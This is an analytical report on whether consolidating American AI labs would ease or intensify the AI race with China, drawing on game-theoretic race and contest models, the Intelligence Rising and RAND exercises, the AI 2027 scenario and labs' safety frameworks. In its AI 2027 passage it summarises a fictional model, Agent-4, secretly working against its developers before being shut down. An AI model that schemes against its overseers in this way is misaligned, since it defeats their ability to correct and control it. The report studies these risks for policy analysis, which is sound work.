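One variation, in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, is especially relevant to a merger that leaves a Chinese project running. Each state benefits less from its own caution, since its rival may cause a disaster anyway. If the two contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 1 and neither knows its own capability, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions counted.

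*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also models two states, but lets them wait before deploying the technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each turn. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 3 the technology is safe. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster.

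Stafford and colleagues describe a "frustrated laggard", a state that is behind, hates losing and will gamble on a risky AI system that has some chance of working. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so a close race can be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the gap is safer than a tie. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who fell behind also leaned toward the unsafe option.

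A longer American lead may not always be good. A merger that moved China from nearly level to somewhat behind might make it reckless, while one that left it hopelessly behind might make it give up. In a version of the model with three racers, the safest arrangement when enmity is moderate can be two leaders and one laggard. Two evenly matched American labs ahead of a Chinese developer would closely resemble that arrangement, and a merger between them would end it.

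Better safety research can also raise the risk of disaster. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the leader and the laggard both hold off on using the most powerful version when each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both use it at once. An improvement from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. A merged project that pooled its safety research could have this effect if it made a system just safe enough that both countries would use it. In the model, lower enmity never raises the risk.

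### Newer models with more developers

Three recent models vary the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that competitors are most reckless when there are two of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds instead that risk rises with the number of firms, as does *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The table compares two of these models with the 2013 model, using illustrative values for all three.

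| Chance of catastrophe | 2 racers | 3 racers | 5 racers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (µ and enmity 1, capabilities public) | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Polborn (prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, very decisive contest) | 42% | 39% | 32% |
| Gan (three labs set at 75%) | 53% | 75% | 81% |

In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions help a player win, but the loosest restrictions set the chance of catastrophe for everybody. With many players, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to make a player win, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for it, so it has less reason to loosen them. Combining every American lab, with China close behind, would leave two players, and in the model each would have more reason to loosen restrictions than if there were many.

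The result holds only if the prize for winning is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. It also describes the best available equilibrium, but there is always another in which every developer is totally reckless. Most importantly, in the model a fourth or fifth developer adds no danger of its own unless it is the most reckless. If every developer might have its own accident, like the extra draws from the urn in the debate over Forethought's note, extra developers could easily increase the danger.

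In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In it, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is a fairly direct argument for consolidation. The same research also supports a cautious government project that competes with private labs and encourages them to slow down, which would not require a merger.

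In Gan's model, labs choose how much computing power to put into making models more capable. A lab that waits another month reduces the shared danger but loses some of its chance at a commercial prize. The model measures danger in units of accumulated hazard, with 1.39 units equal to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts the delay only if it removes at least 0.050 units when there are two labs, 0.083 when there are three and 0.106 when there are four. The threshold rises because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard, which shrinks as labs join, and because a lab that doesn't wait can take chances at the prize from more rivals.

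Gan assumes that the industry is equally dangerous at a given pace however many labs it contains. If each lab instead poses a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as the number of labs grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five labs. Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while a single research limit binding all three cuts it by 69 points. A single lab would have the same incentives as labs under that limit.

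All these models treat a single developer as the safest case, so the effect of an American merger depends largely on how close Chinese developers are. If they are too far behind to win, the merger reduces the number of racers from several to one. If they are close, it leaves two, and Polborn and Gan disagree about whether two racers are safer than several.

### Knowledge when rivals can respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond later to make a rival stop cutting corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they settle into pacing, slowing down so that safety can keep up. At intermediate levels, either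 can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, a merger that put American AI behind military secrecy could prevent the two countries from slowing down together, even if the same secrecy would be safer in a race where each side moves only once.

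### Inputs nobody has measured

Nobody has measured enmity, although it changes the answer in almost every model of states. Measuring it would require knowing how American and Chinese leaders compare the other side's victory with a disaster that hurts both, and how lab executives compare a competitor's victory with the same disaster. Roussel and colleagues use a similar quantity, the size of the winner's advantage, and also have to assume how safe a racing country would be, which they set at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

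The value of a head start is a little easier to study. By Gan's figures, arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but that number comes from choosing the contest's strength so that three labs would devote half their computing power to research. Researchers could test it for commercial competition using sales data from after past model releases, though they would learn much less about what a head start is worth to an army. Labs could also check their own records for how many weeks they gained by shortening particular safety tests, which would help estimate µ.

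Gan's model also takes the chance of catastrophe as an input. Its 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which labs go at full speed. If the chance is below about 11.8%, the labs in the model do not choose the assumed pace, however strong the commercial competition is. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, so they do not refute the scenario, but the model's result depends heavily on accepting the scenario's higher estimate.

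The models also leave out the merger itself. Gan models American labs without a foreign rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as single players, though it acknowledges that private firms and smaller states may be racing too. A model of Washington's choice would need to put several American firms and a Chinese rival in the same race, set a separate level of enmity for each pair, and then merge the American firms.

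## Models of rivalry inside and between groups

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Economists have modeled contests with this structure since the 1990s. Their usual examples are regions competing for federal money or departments competing for a firm's budget, but the same mathematics can show how a Chinese rival might respond when American firms merge.

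### A contest for one prize

The simplest model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for one prize, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Effort means any resource a rival puts into winning, such as money, chips or researchers' time. A rival that puts in 2 of the 10 total units of effort has a 20% chance. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists research and development, litigation, sports and military conflict among the situations that fit this kind of model.

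Suppose N rivals each value the prize at V. If one rival puts in effort x and all rivals together put in T, that rival's expected gain is V × x/T − x. Each extra unit of effort raises its chance of winning by (T − x)/T², so it adds effort until V(T − x)/T² = 1. Equal rivals all put in the same effort, so x = T/N. Total effort is therefore T = V(N − 1)/N, and each rival puts in V(N − 1)/N².

The table applies these formulas to three American firms and one Chinese rival. If the sides value the prize differently, each follows the same rule with its own value.

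| Situation | American effort | Chinese effort | Total effort | China's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate American firms, all stakes V | 0.5625V | 0.1875V | 0.75V | 25% |
| Merger, stakes unchanged | 0.25V | 0.25V | 0.5V | 50% |
| Merger, both stakes rise to 1.5V | 0.375V | 0.375V | 0.75V | 50% |
| Merger, only the American stake rises, to 3V | 0.5625V | 0.1875V | 0.75V | 25% |

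If the stakes stay the same, the merger cuts total effort by a third, because the American firms stop spending to beat each other. But the Chinese rival spends a third more than before, even though it has become no more hostile or afraid. It now faces 0.25V of American effort instead of 0.5625V, so extra spending improves its chances more than it did before the merger. American effort falls by 0.3125V and Chinese effort rises by 0.0625V, so the Chinese increase offsets about a fifth of the American reduction.

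The merger might also convince both governments that more is at stake. If each then values the prize at 1.5V, total spending returns to 0.75V and China spends twice as much as it did before the merger. The race would then have moved to the international level, because two states would be spending as much against each other as four rivals did. In this model, people who disagree about how Beijing would interpret an American merger are therefore disagreeing about whether it would raise the stakes by more or less than half.

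In the last row, only the merged project's stake rises, to 3V. A government might value winning that much if it counted benefits to the whole country that no single firm could collect. The project then spends exactly what the three firms spent, and every other figure also matches the original race. If the American stake rose to 9V, China would spend only 0.09V, because it would have little hope of winning. But American effort would reach 0.81V, so total effort would be higher than in the original race.

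Supporters of a merger could object that pooled researchers and chips should achieve more per dollar. If the merged project made three times as much progress per dollar, and the stakes stayed at V, it would spend only 0.1875V and still have a 75% chance of winning. China would spend the same as before the merger. The United States would be much better off, but AI would not slow down, because the project would need only a third of the money to make as much progress as the three firms did.

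The stakes can matter more than the number of rivals. Going from four equal rivals to two lowers total spending from 0.75V to 0.5V, and adding rivals can never push it above V. In a more general version of the contest, a small advantage in effort can bring a large advantage in the odds of winning. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) proved in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game* that even then, total spending does not exceed V on average. But V itself has no obvious ceiling if leaders come to believe that AI will decide their country's survival.

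The Tullock contest is a poor guide to whether a merger would make a joint pause easier, because its formula rules one out. If neither side spent anything, either could win outright by spending a dollar. Other formulas, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' spending, allow both sides to stop.

### Winning the prize and then fighting over it

The merged project in these examples acts as one person, but a real one would contain former competitors who might still fight over the profits. Katz and Tokatlidu (1996), in *Group competition for rents*, studied a contest in two stages. Groups first compete for a prize, and then the winning group's members, who have not agreed on how to share it, compete for it among themselves. Winning the first stage helps every member, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. They found that the total resources wasted on competing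 depend on how people are divided into groups as well as on how many people there are, and that less is wasted when the groups are unequal in size.

Wärneryd (1997), in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization*, used the idea to defend federalism. If regions compete for a share of national wealth and districts within the winning region then compete for their shares, total spending on the competition is lower than if every district competed at once under a single central government. Members put less effort into winning for their group when they know they will have to fight each other for the prize afterwards.

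*On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) gives formulas for the size of this effect. If three American and three Chinese labs all compete separately, they spend a total of 0.83V, where V is the value of the prize. If they form two national groups that compete first with each other and then internally, they spend 0.72V. Only 0.06V goes into the contest between the countries, and the winning country's labs spend the other 0.67V competing with each other. Grouping the labs therefore reduces total spending somewhat and moves most of what remains into the contest within the winning country.

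The result changes when three American members face one united Chinese rival. The first two rows of the table use Dasgupta and Gupta's formulas. The third applies the same contest to members who have already agreed on equal shares, and the last shows the full merger from the earlier example.

| How the American members deal with their own rivalry | Effort against each other | American effort against China | Chinese effort | China's chance of winning |
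|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight over the prize after beating China | 0.07V on average | 0.01V | 0.09V | 90% |
| They choose a champion before facing China | 0.17V | 0.25V | 0.25V | 50% |
| They agree on equal shares but each decides what to contribute | 0 | 0.06V | 0.19V | 75% |
| A director controls all spending | 0 | 0.25V | 0.25V | 50% |

The first arrangement involves the least total effort, 0.17V, because the American members hardly try to beat China. Each expects to keep only a ninth of the prize, net of its effort in the internal contest. Each member's expected profit is about 0.008V, compared with 0.0625V if the three firms had stayed separate.

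According to *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, the two-stage design makes an advance agreement on shares impossible, but real companies could sign one when they formed a joint venture. The third row suggests that such an agreement would end the internal fight but leave a free-rider problem, since each company would pay the full cost of its contribution and receive a third of the benefit. To match China's effort, the venture would also need a director who could order the companies to contribute.

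The second arrangement resembles a project that begins by choosing which lab's researchers and designs to use. Dasgupta and Gupta compare it to the policy of the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek, who fought the Communists from 1931 to 1937 while Japanese forces advanced into China, and only then agreed to a truce to fight Japan. In their model, a divided group does best by settling its internal contest first if the outside rival will wait, but it loses the prize if the rival won't. A Chinese AI developer would have no reason to pause while the Americans chose a lab, although the Americans would lose much less if they took a month to choose than if they took a year.

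### Fighting colleagues and foreigners at the same time

Members of a national AI project would probably compete with each other for chips and promotions while the project competed with China. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2004) models this kind of situation. In the model, each person divides a fixed amount of time among producing something valuable, fighting for their group's share of it, and fighting for their own share within the group.

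Münster's result depends on how strong the two contests are. A contest is strong if effort makes a large difference to who wins, and if effort decides most of the division (the rest is shared equally). Call the strength of the inside contest A and of the outside contest B. With n people in G equal groups, the time spent on each activity is in these proportions:

- A(n − G) for fighting inside the group
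- B(G − 1) for fighting other groups
- h for production, where h measures how quickly output grows as people put in more productive effort

Here are the results for two groups of three, such as three American and three Chinese labs, with h set at 1.

| Strength of the contests | Time fighting inside | Time fighting outside | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Outside contest becomes four times as strong | 44% | 44% | 11% |
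| Inside contest becomes a quarter as strong | 33% | 33% | 33% |

People fight their colleagues less when the outside contest intensifies. Münster calls this the group cohesion effect and notes that psychologists and anthropologists have often observed it. An American project might therefore have less trouble with internal politics if its members felt threatened by China.

The reverse effect is more worrying for supporters of a merger. When the inside contest weakens, people have more time, and in this example they spend half of it on the outside contest. Less rivalry among the American labs could therefore intensify the race with China even if nobody valued victory more. But the example weakens the inside contest in both countries, and an American merger alone would not do that. Münster also reports that the empirical evidence for this reverse effect is much weaker than the evidence for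 group cohesion.

Both effects depend on a limit on total resources. In another version that Münster solved, people compete for a fixed prize and can spend as much as they like, and the strength of one contest doesn't affect effort in the other. Over a few months, AI labs are closer to the version with limited resources, because they can't quickly find more expert researchers or build more data centers. Over several years, a government could pay for more of both, so peace between the labs would free up less effort for competing with China.

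Timing also explains much of Wärneryd's case for dividing people into groups. Münster finds that if both contests take place at once and are equally strong, the number of groups does not change total waste. The six labs in the earlier example would spend 0.83V, the same as if they had never formed groups.

If one contest is stronger than the other, the number of groups matters again. If the contest between organizations has a strength of 4 and the contest inside them has a strength of 1, six separate labs spend 5% of their time productively. That rises to 11% if they form two national groups and 17% if all six join a single group. If the contest between organizations instead has a strength of 0.25, productive time falls from 44% with six separate labs to 19% with two national groups.

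Whether a merger would reduce wasteful rivalry therefore depends on whether people fight harder inside a state project than companies do in a market. Soviet missile design bureaus competed fiercely inside one state's program, so a state project would not necessarily have less infighting. In the model, including China is also better whenever rivalry between organizations is stronger than rivalry inside them, but this result rests on the model's assumption that a joint American-Chinese project is no harder to set up than an American one.

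### Mergers and the speed of innovation

Having fewer competitors could slow innovation or speed it up. A company with fewer rivals has less reason to replace a product that already earns it money. But it also keeps more of the profit from an invention, since fewer competitors can copy it, and it spends less on research that a rival is already doing. Which effect is larger depends on the industry.

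Models give conflicting predictions about how the remaining frontier AI competitors would react to a merger. Each remaining rival spends more in the Tullock contest but slows down in Gan's model. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three competing labs, each puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, and the period lasts 18 months. With two labs, the share falls to 11% and the period lasts 27.7 months. With four, the share rises to 95% and the period lasts 14.6 months.

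The models differ partly because the labs in Gan's model share the risk of a catastrophe, while rivals in a Tullock contest do not. If China's leaders saw advanced AI mainly as a prize, they might respond to an American merger by spending more, as in the Tullock contest. If they also feared a catastrophe that would harm China, they might have a reason to slow down. Neither model can show which motive would be stronger.

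*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far developers will go before they stop. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop for good at any time. Going further raises profits but risks a disaster that would end profits for both firms. A firm whose rival has made no progress stops when the percentage gain in profit no longer justifies the extra risk. Two active rivals always go at least that far. They go no further if each can see immediately when the other stops and one firm's progress doesn't change the percentage gain the other gets from its own.

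Merging two firms would change little under those conditions. It could matter a great deal if the firms were slow to notice each other's decisions, because one that stopped might fall behind before its rival followed. With long enough delays, both may keep going until a disaster happens. Better monitoring could therefore provide some of a merger's intended benefits, although Fudenberg and Koh find that it can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other. Each may then wait to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

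*Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) found that whether firms would choose to merge depends on the number of competitors, how decisive the contest is, and how the merged firm competes afterwards. In the example with three American firms and one Chinese rival, merging raises the Americans' combined expected profit from 0.1875V to 0.25V, which gives them a reason to merge. The Chinese rival gains more, since its expected profit rises from 0.0625V to 0.25V, even though it does nothing to arrange the deal.

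The merging firms' combined profit falls, however, when the merger leaves more outsiders. If only two of the three American firms merge, it drops from 0.125V to 0.111V. If all three merge but face three Chinese rivals, it drops from 0.083V to 0.063V. Firms in those positions would merge only with a subsidy, a government order or large savings from pooling their work.

These figures assume that the merged firm makes only one attempt at the prize. It could instead keep several competing products. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck and colleagues, 2002) finds that this choice depends on whether additional effort on one product brings increasing or diminishing returns. An AI project would face a similar choice between one enormous training run and several rival designs, and keeping several would preserve some of the competition that the merger was meant to end.

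### Effort is not the same as danger

The main limit of these contest models is that they measure effort but mostly ignore its purpose. One project could spend heavily on testing, security and research into controlling AI, especially if it needed a safe system to win, while another could spend much less and release a dangerous model. Models in which racing teams choose their own level of safety address this more directly.

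Gan's figures show that labs can race harder while the danger falls. In the original three-lab race, each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, the labs respond by raising the share they use to improve capabilities from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls to 53.6%, though it would have fallen further if the labs had kept to their original pace.

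Low effort can also be dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger begins once capabilities get ahead of safety research and continues, even after both firms pause, until safety research catches up.

If American and Chinese spending fell after a merger, that would be weak evidence that the merger had made AI safer. Better evidence would be the share of computing power both sides used for safety, and whether their methods for controlling AI worked on their most capable models.

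## Tabletop exercises, scenarios and laboratory experiments

Mathematical models give each racer a fixed goal and calculate its best choice. In exercises and experiments, people play the racers and make the choices themselves, which can reveal reactions that the models leave out. But the designers still decide who takes part, what each side knows and when the game ends.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the race to build advanced AI. It typically has four teams, playing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours, and a shortened one takes about three. The game's creators also built an online version, but they find in-person games more instructive.

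*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The facilitators saw races destabilize the simulated world, and saw players negotiate international agreements that then came under strain.

Those lessons are about racing in general and are hard to apply to a merger. When only one of the four teams is an American company, there is no domestic race for a merger to end. With enough players, the game can include Google or another company, which makes it more useful for this question.

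Timing also makes the results hard to interpret. A team playing Washington will probably take over a company when the game is already going badly, perhaps because China has caught up or a model has escaped. If a disaster follows, the takeover may have caused it or may have come too late to prevent it. Facilitators could distinguish these explanations by running games in pairs, with the American companies merged from the start in one and separate in the other. Even then, the China team's moves would show only what its members believe about Beijing.

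### RAND's crisis exercises

The RAND Corporation, a research organization that often advises the US government, runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI." Participants act as the president's senior national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours per run, that averages 13 or 14 people each. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

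The scenario closest to the merger question is Two Moonshots, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes after six runs. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks Washington for direct support.

Participants often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give the labs access to sensitive or even classified data, and wanted a framework for the government and AI companies to work together. These measures would help American labs go faster without merging them.

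How aggressive participants were depended on their beliefs about AI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took more seriously options that might destabilize relations with China, and some of their proposals would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety would give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

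In Two Moonshots, American players responded to a Chinese national AI project, which makes it a rough test of how Beijing might react to an American merger. Some players wanted to move faster, as we would expect if a merger would move the race abroad, while others wanted to negotiate. If Chinese officials are divided in the same way, Beijing's response would depend on which group prevailed. The test is rough because the players were responding to a huge budget and a 12-month deadline as well as to state control, and a merger intended to make AI safer might have neither that budget nor that deadline. RAND also scripted China's move in advance, so no one could respond to the American plan on China's behalf.

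Players in the exercise had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI, a problem mostly missing from both causal arguments. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. A merger would let officials see inside the American labs, so they would no longer have to rely on a company's word about its own progress, but it would not help them judge China's.

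Another RAND study, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), compares centralized and decentralized development using scenarios instead of a game. It describes eight possible futures, including "Cold War 2," in which decentralized development strengthens American rivals, especially China. This scenario is a reason to centralize for people who want the United States to finish ahead, but it doesn't show that centralizing would end the race, since a country can finish ahead by racing harder.

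Some forecasters doubt a merger would happen. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise that found a second Manhattan Project infeasible because of the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. President Trump's interest in owning shares of AI companies suggests this view could change. The column recommends a partnership modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the government program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines.

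### The merger in AI 2027

The most detailed account of an American merger is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. By August 2027, OpenBrain's models are doing most of its research. The White House prepares several options for winning the race, and the merger begins as one of them. Under this plan, if China threatens the American lead, the government would use the Defense Production Act to take other American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers.

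China has already merged its own developers by then. Because it has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, it has devoted almost all of it to DeepCent. This matches Aschenbrenner's expectation that China will make an all-out effort whatever Washington does with its labs.

In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings.

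In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, down from 70 times with Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay.

The merger comes in November, when the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree not to fight in court and accept token payments for their chips. In return, they and many of their staff join the project, and the executives share power with government officials.

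The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The United States has about 70% in total, but about 20% stays out of the merger because it is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

Aschenbrenner expects a merger to create a lead that the project can then use for a pause. In *AI 2027* the pause comes first, while the American companies are still separate, and the merger is an attempt to make up for the lost time. A narrow majority of the committee decides to slow OpenBrain down because of researchers' fears, a leak to the press and public anger.

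The merged project uses some of its new advantage to improve safety. Hundreds of researchers join and help build Safer-2, which in the story really has the right goals. By February 2028 its successor, Safer-3, makes AI research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model. Safer-3 offers the president options, including a deal with China that would leave more time to be careful. He chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose," and the United States starts building robots on a huge scale. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April, some people beg for more time to check the system, but the project refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

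China fears OpenBrain's computing advantage. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States won't agree. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the available methods of catching cheaters. The United States tightens its export controls instead. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% in February. The two governments agree to a treaty only in July 2028, after superhuman AI systems on both sides work out the terms.

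The other ending has no American merger:

| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on Agent-4, October 2027 | 6–4 to slow down | 6–4 to keep using it |
| American merger | November 2027 | None |
| DeepCent's position | Level in December, then slightly behind | Three months behind in November |
| What China wants | A mutual slowdown | A treaty to pause, for which it offers major concessions |
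| What the United States does | Makes no deal at first and tightens export controls, then agrees to a treaty in July 2028 | Refuses because it is winning, then agrees to a treaty in 2029 |
| Outcome | A small committee controls superintelligence | AI kills everyone |

In both endings of AI 2027, China asks for a slowdown and the United States keeps racing until each country has superhuman AI. The merger therefore does little to stop the race between them. The better outcome in the slowdown ending comes mainly from the vote to stop using Agent-4 and from the new safety methods. A version in which OpenBrain slowed down without the other companies merging would show how much the merger added.

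*AI 2027* also depicts little racing between American labs that a merger could end. In July 2027 the other American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for regulations to slow OpenBrain down. When OpenBrain's leaders resist a pause, they cite DeepCent, their Chinese rival.

A later variant made with the AI Futures Project, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, instead gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only one month behind going into 2027, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A merger in that scenario could relieve far more domestic pressure.

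A scenario is an argument in story form, and its writers choose how Beijing responds. *AI 2027* describes itself as an attempt to predict the future, not a recommendation of either ending. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, said in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his co-authors don't expect full nationalization of the AI companies. But a month-by-month story has to include steps that a general argument can leave out. In *AI 2027*, rival executives accept a merger because they get a share of the power, and officials find a reason to keep going once they have the lead they wanted.

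### Stronger racers and weaker reasons for a deal

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh considers policies that might lead to a merger. Under one plan, called "burn the lead," the US government would help build a lead of at least a year by working with willing AI projects and sabotaging others, including Chinese ones, and then use that lead for safety research. Marsh thinks this would be safer than leaving the labs to race each other, but calls the resulting race with China "pretty terrible" compared with an agreement to slow down.

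The difficulty is how such a race would end. The United States could try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it doesn't fully trust. China could anticipate either move and escalate, possibly to war. The two countries could also make a deal later, but by then they would have many more chips to track and would trust each other less.

Marsh is wary of a law that would let the government consolidate computing power to extend the American lead. Such a law would worsen China's prospects in a race, which might make China more willing to negotiate, but it would also make racing more attractive to the United States. Its effect on a deal therefore depends on which country is reluctant to make one. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China wants an early deal and the United States does not, so a stronger American position would make a deal less likely.

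### Groups that fight harder than theory predicts

Laboratory experiments can test whether people compete harder as members of a group, which is a narrower part of the question. In *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (2010), Abbink, Brandts and colleagues had people spend resources to improve their chances of winning a contest. In some versions individuals competed against each other, and in others groups did.

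Individuals in this game spent more than theory predicts, and groups spent much more than individuals. In theory, a group should spend the same total as one person, because each extra member leaves more of the effort to the others. In the 2007 working paper *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, the groups' losses near the end of the experiment were 257% of the predicted level.

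Groups spent even more when their members could punish each other. In many experiments on shared projects, punishment makes a group better off by discouraging people from leaving the work to others, but in a contest the extra effort is wasted on fighting the other side. A national AI project could severely punish people who held back, for example by firing them or revoking their security clearances. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's defense contract requires clearances even before the merger, and some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they will leak information.

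In a follow-up experiment, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) traced the fighting to parochial altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group but not for outsiders. They measured how cooperative people were in a separate game as well as how they behaved in the conflict. If parochial altruism drives the extra effort, a merged project whose staff saw it as America's team might compete harder against China than a model of self-interested people would predict.

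The overspending could cancel one of a merger's main benefits. In the simplest contest between three American firms and one Chinese rival, a merger cut total effort by a third. If the ratio of actual to predicted effort were 50% higher after the merger than before, total effort would return to its original level.

But that calculation may exaggerate the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic are already groups with loyal employees, and replacing three groups with a larger one is a smaller change than replacing individuals with groups. Participants in laboratory experiments may also spend carelessly when they can lose only a little money, and they face no risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides. The 2026 experiment that imitated an AI race did include an unsafe option. But a closer test of a merger would start with several rivals on one side, combine them halfway through, and measure whether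 the opponent spent more, took more risks or offered to stop.

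## Evidence that American firms are racing each other

It is harder to tell why real companies hurry than why players in an experiment do, because companies have several reasons to hurry. The best evidence that American labs speed up because of each other would be a dated decision, such as a shorter safety test or an earlier release, that a lab made because of a competitor. A statement that embarrasses the speaker's employer is weaker evidence. General complaints about competition are weaker still, since anyone in the industry can make them at little risk.

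### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The clearest documented decisions concern safety frameworks, which are labs' written policies on the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before the matching precautions were ready.

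In an April 2025 update to its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

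Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. If every lab adopted it, one careless release could loosen precautions across the industry, although each lab would still have to stay safer than the careless one. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. It was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it gave its Astra model the highest cybersecurity risk rating, according to its *Path to Astra*. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

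Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The news site Semafor quoted a company executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

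Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the stricter industry-wide standard only in certain situations. The first two rows of the table apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
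|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
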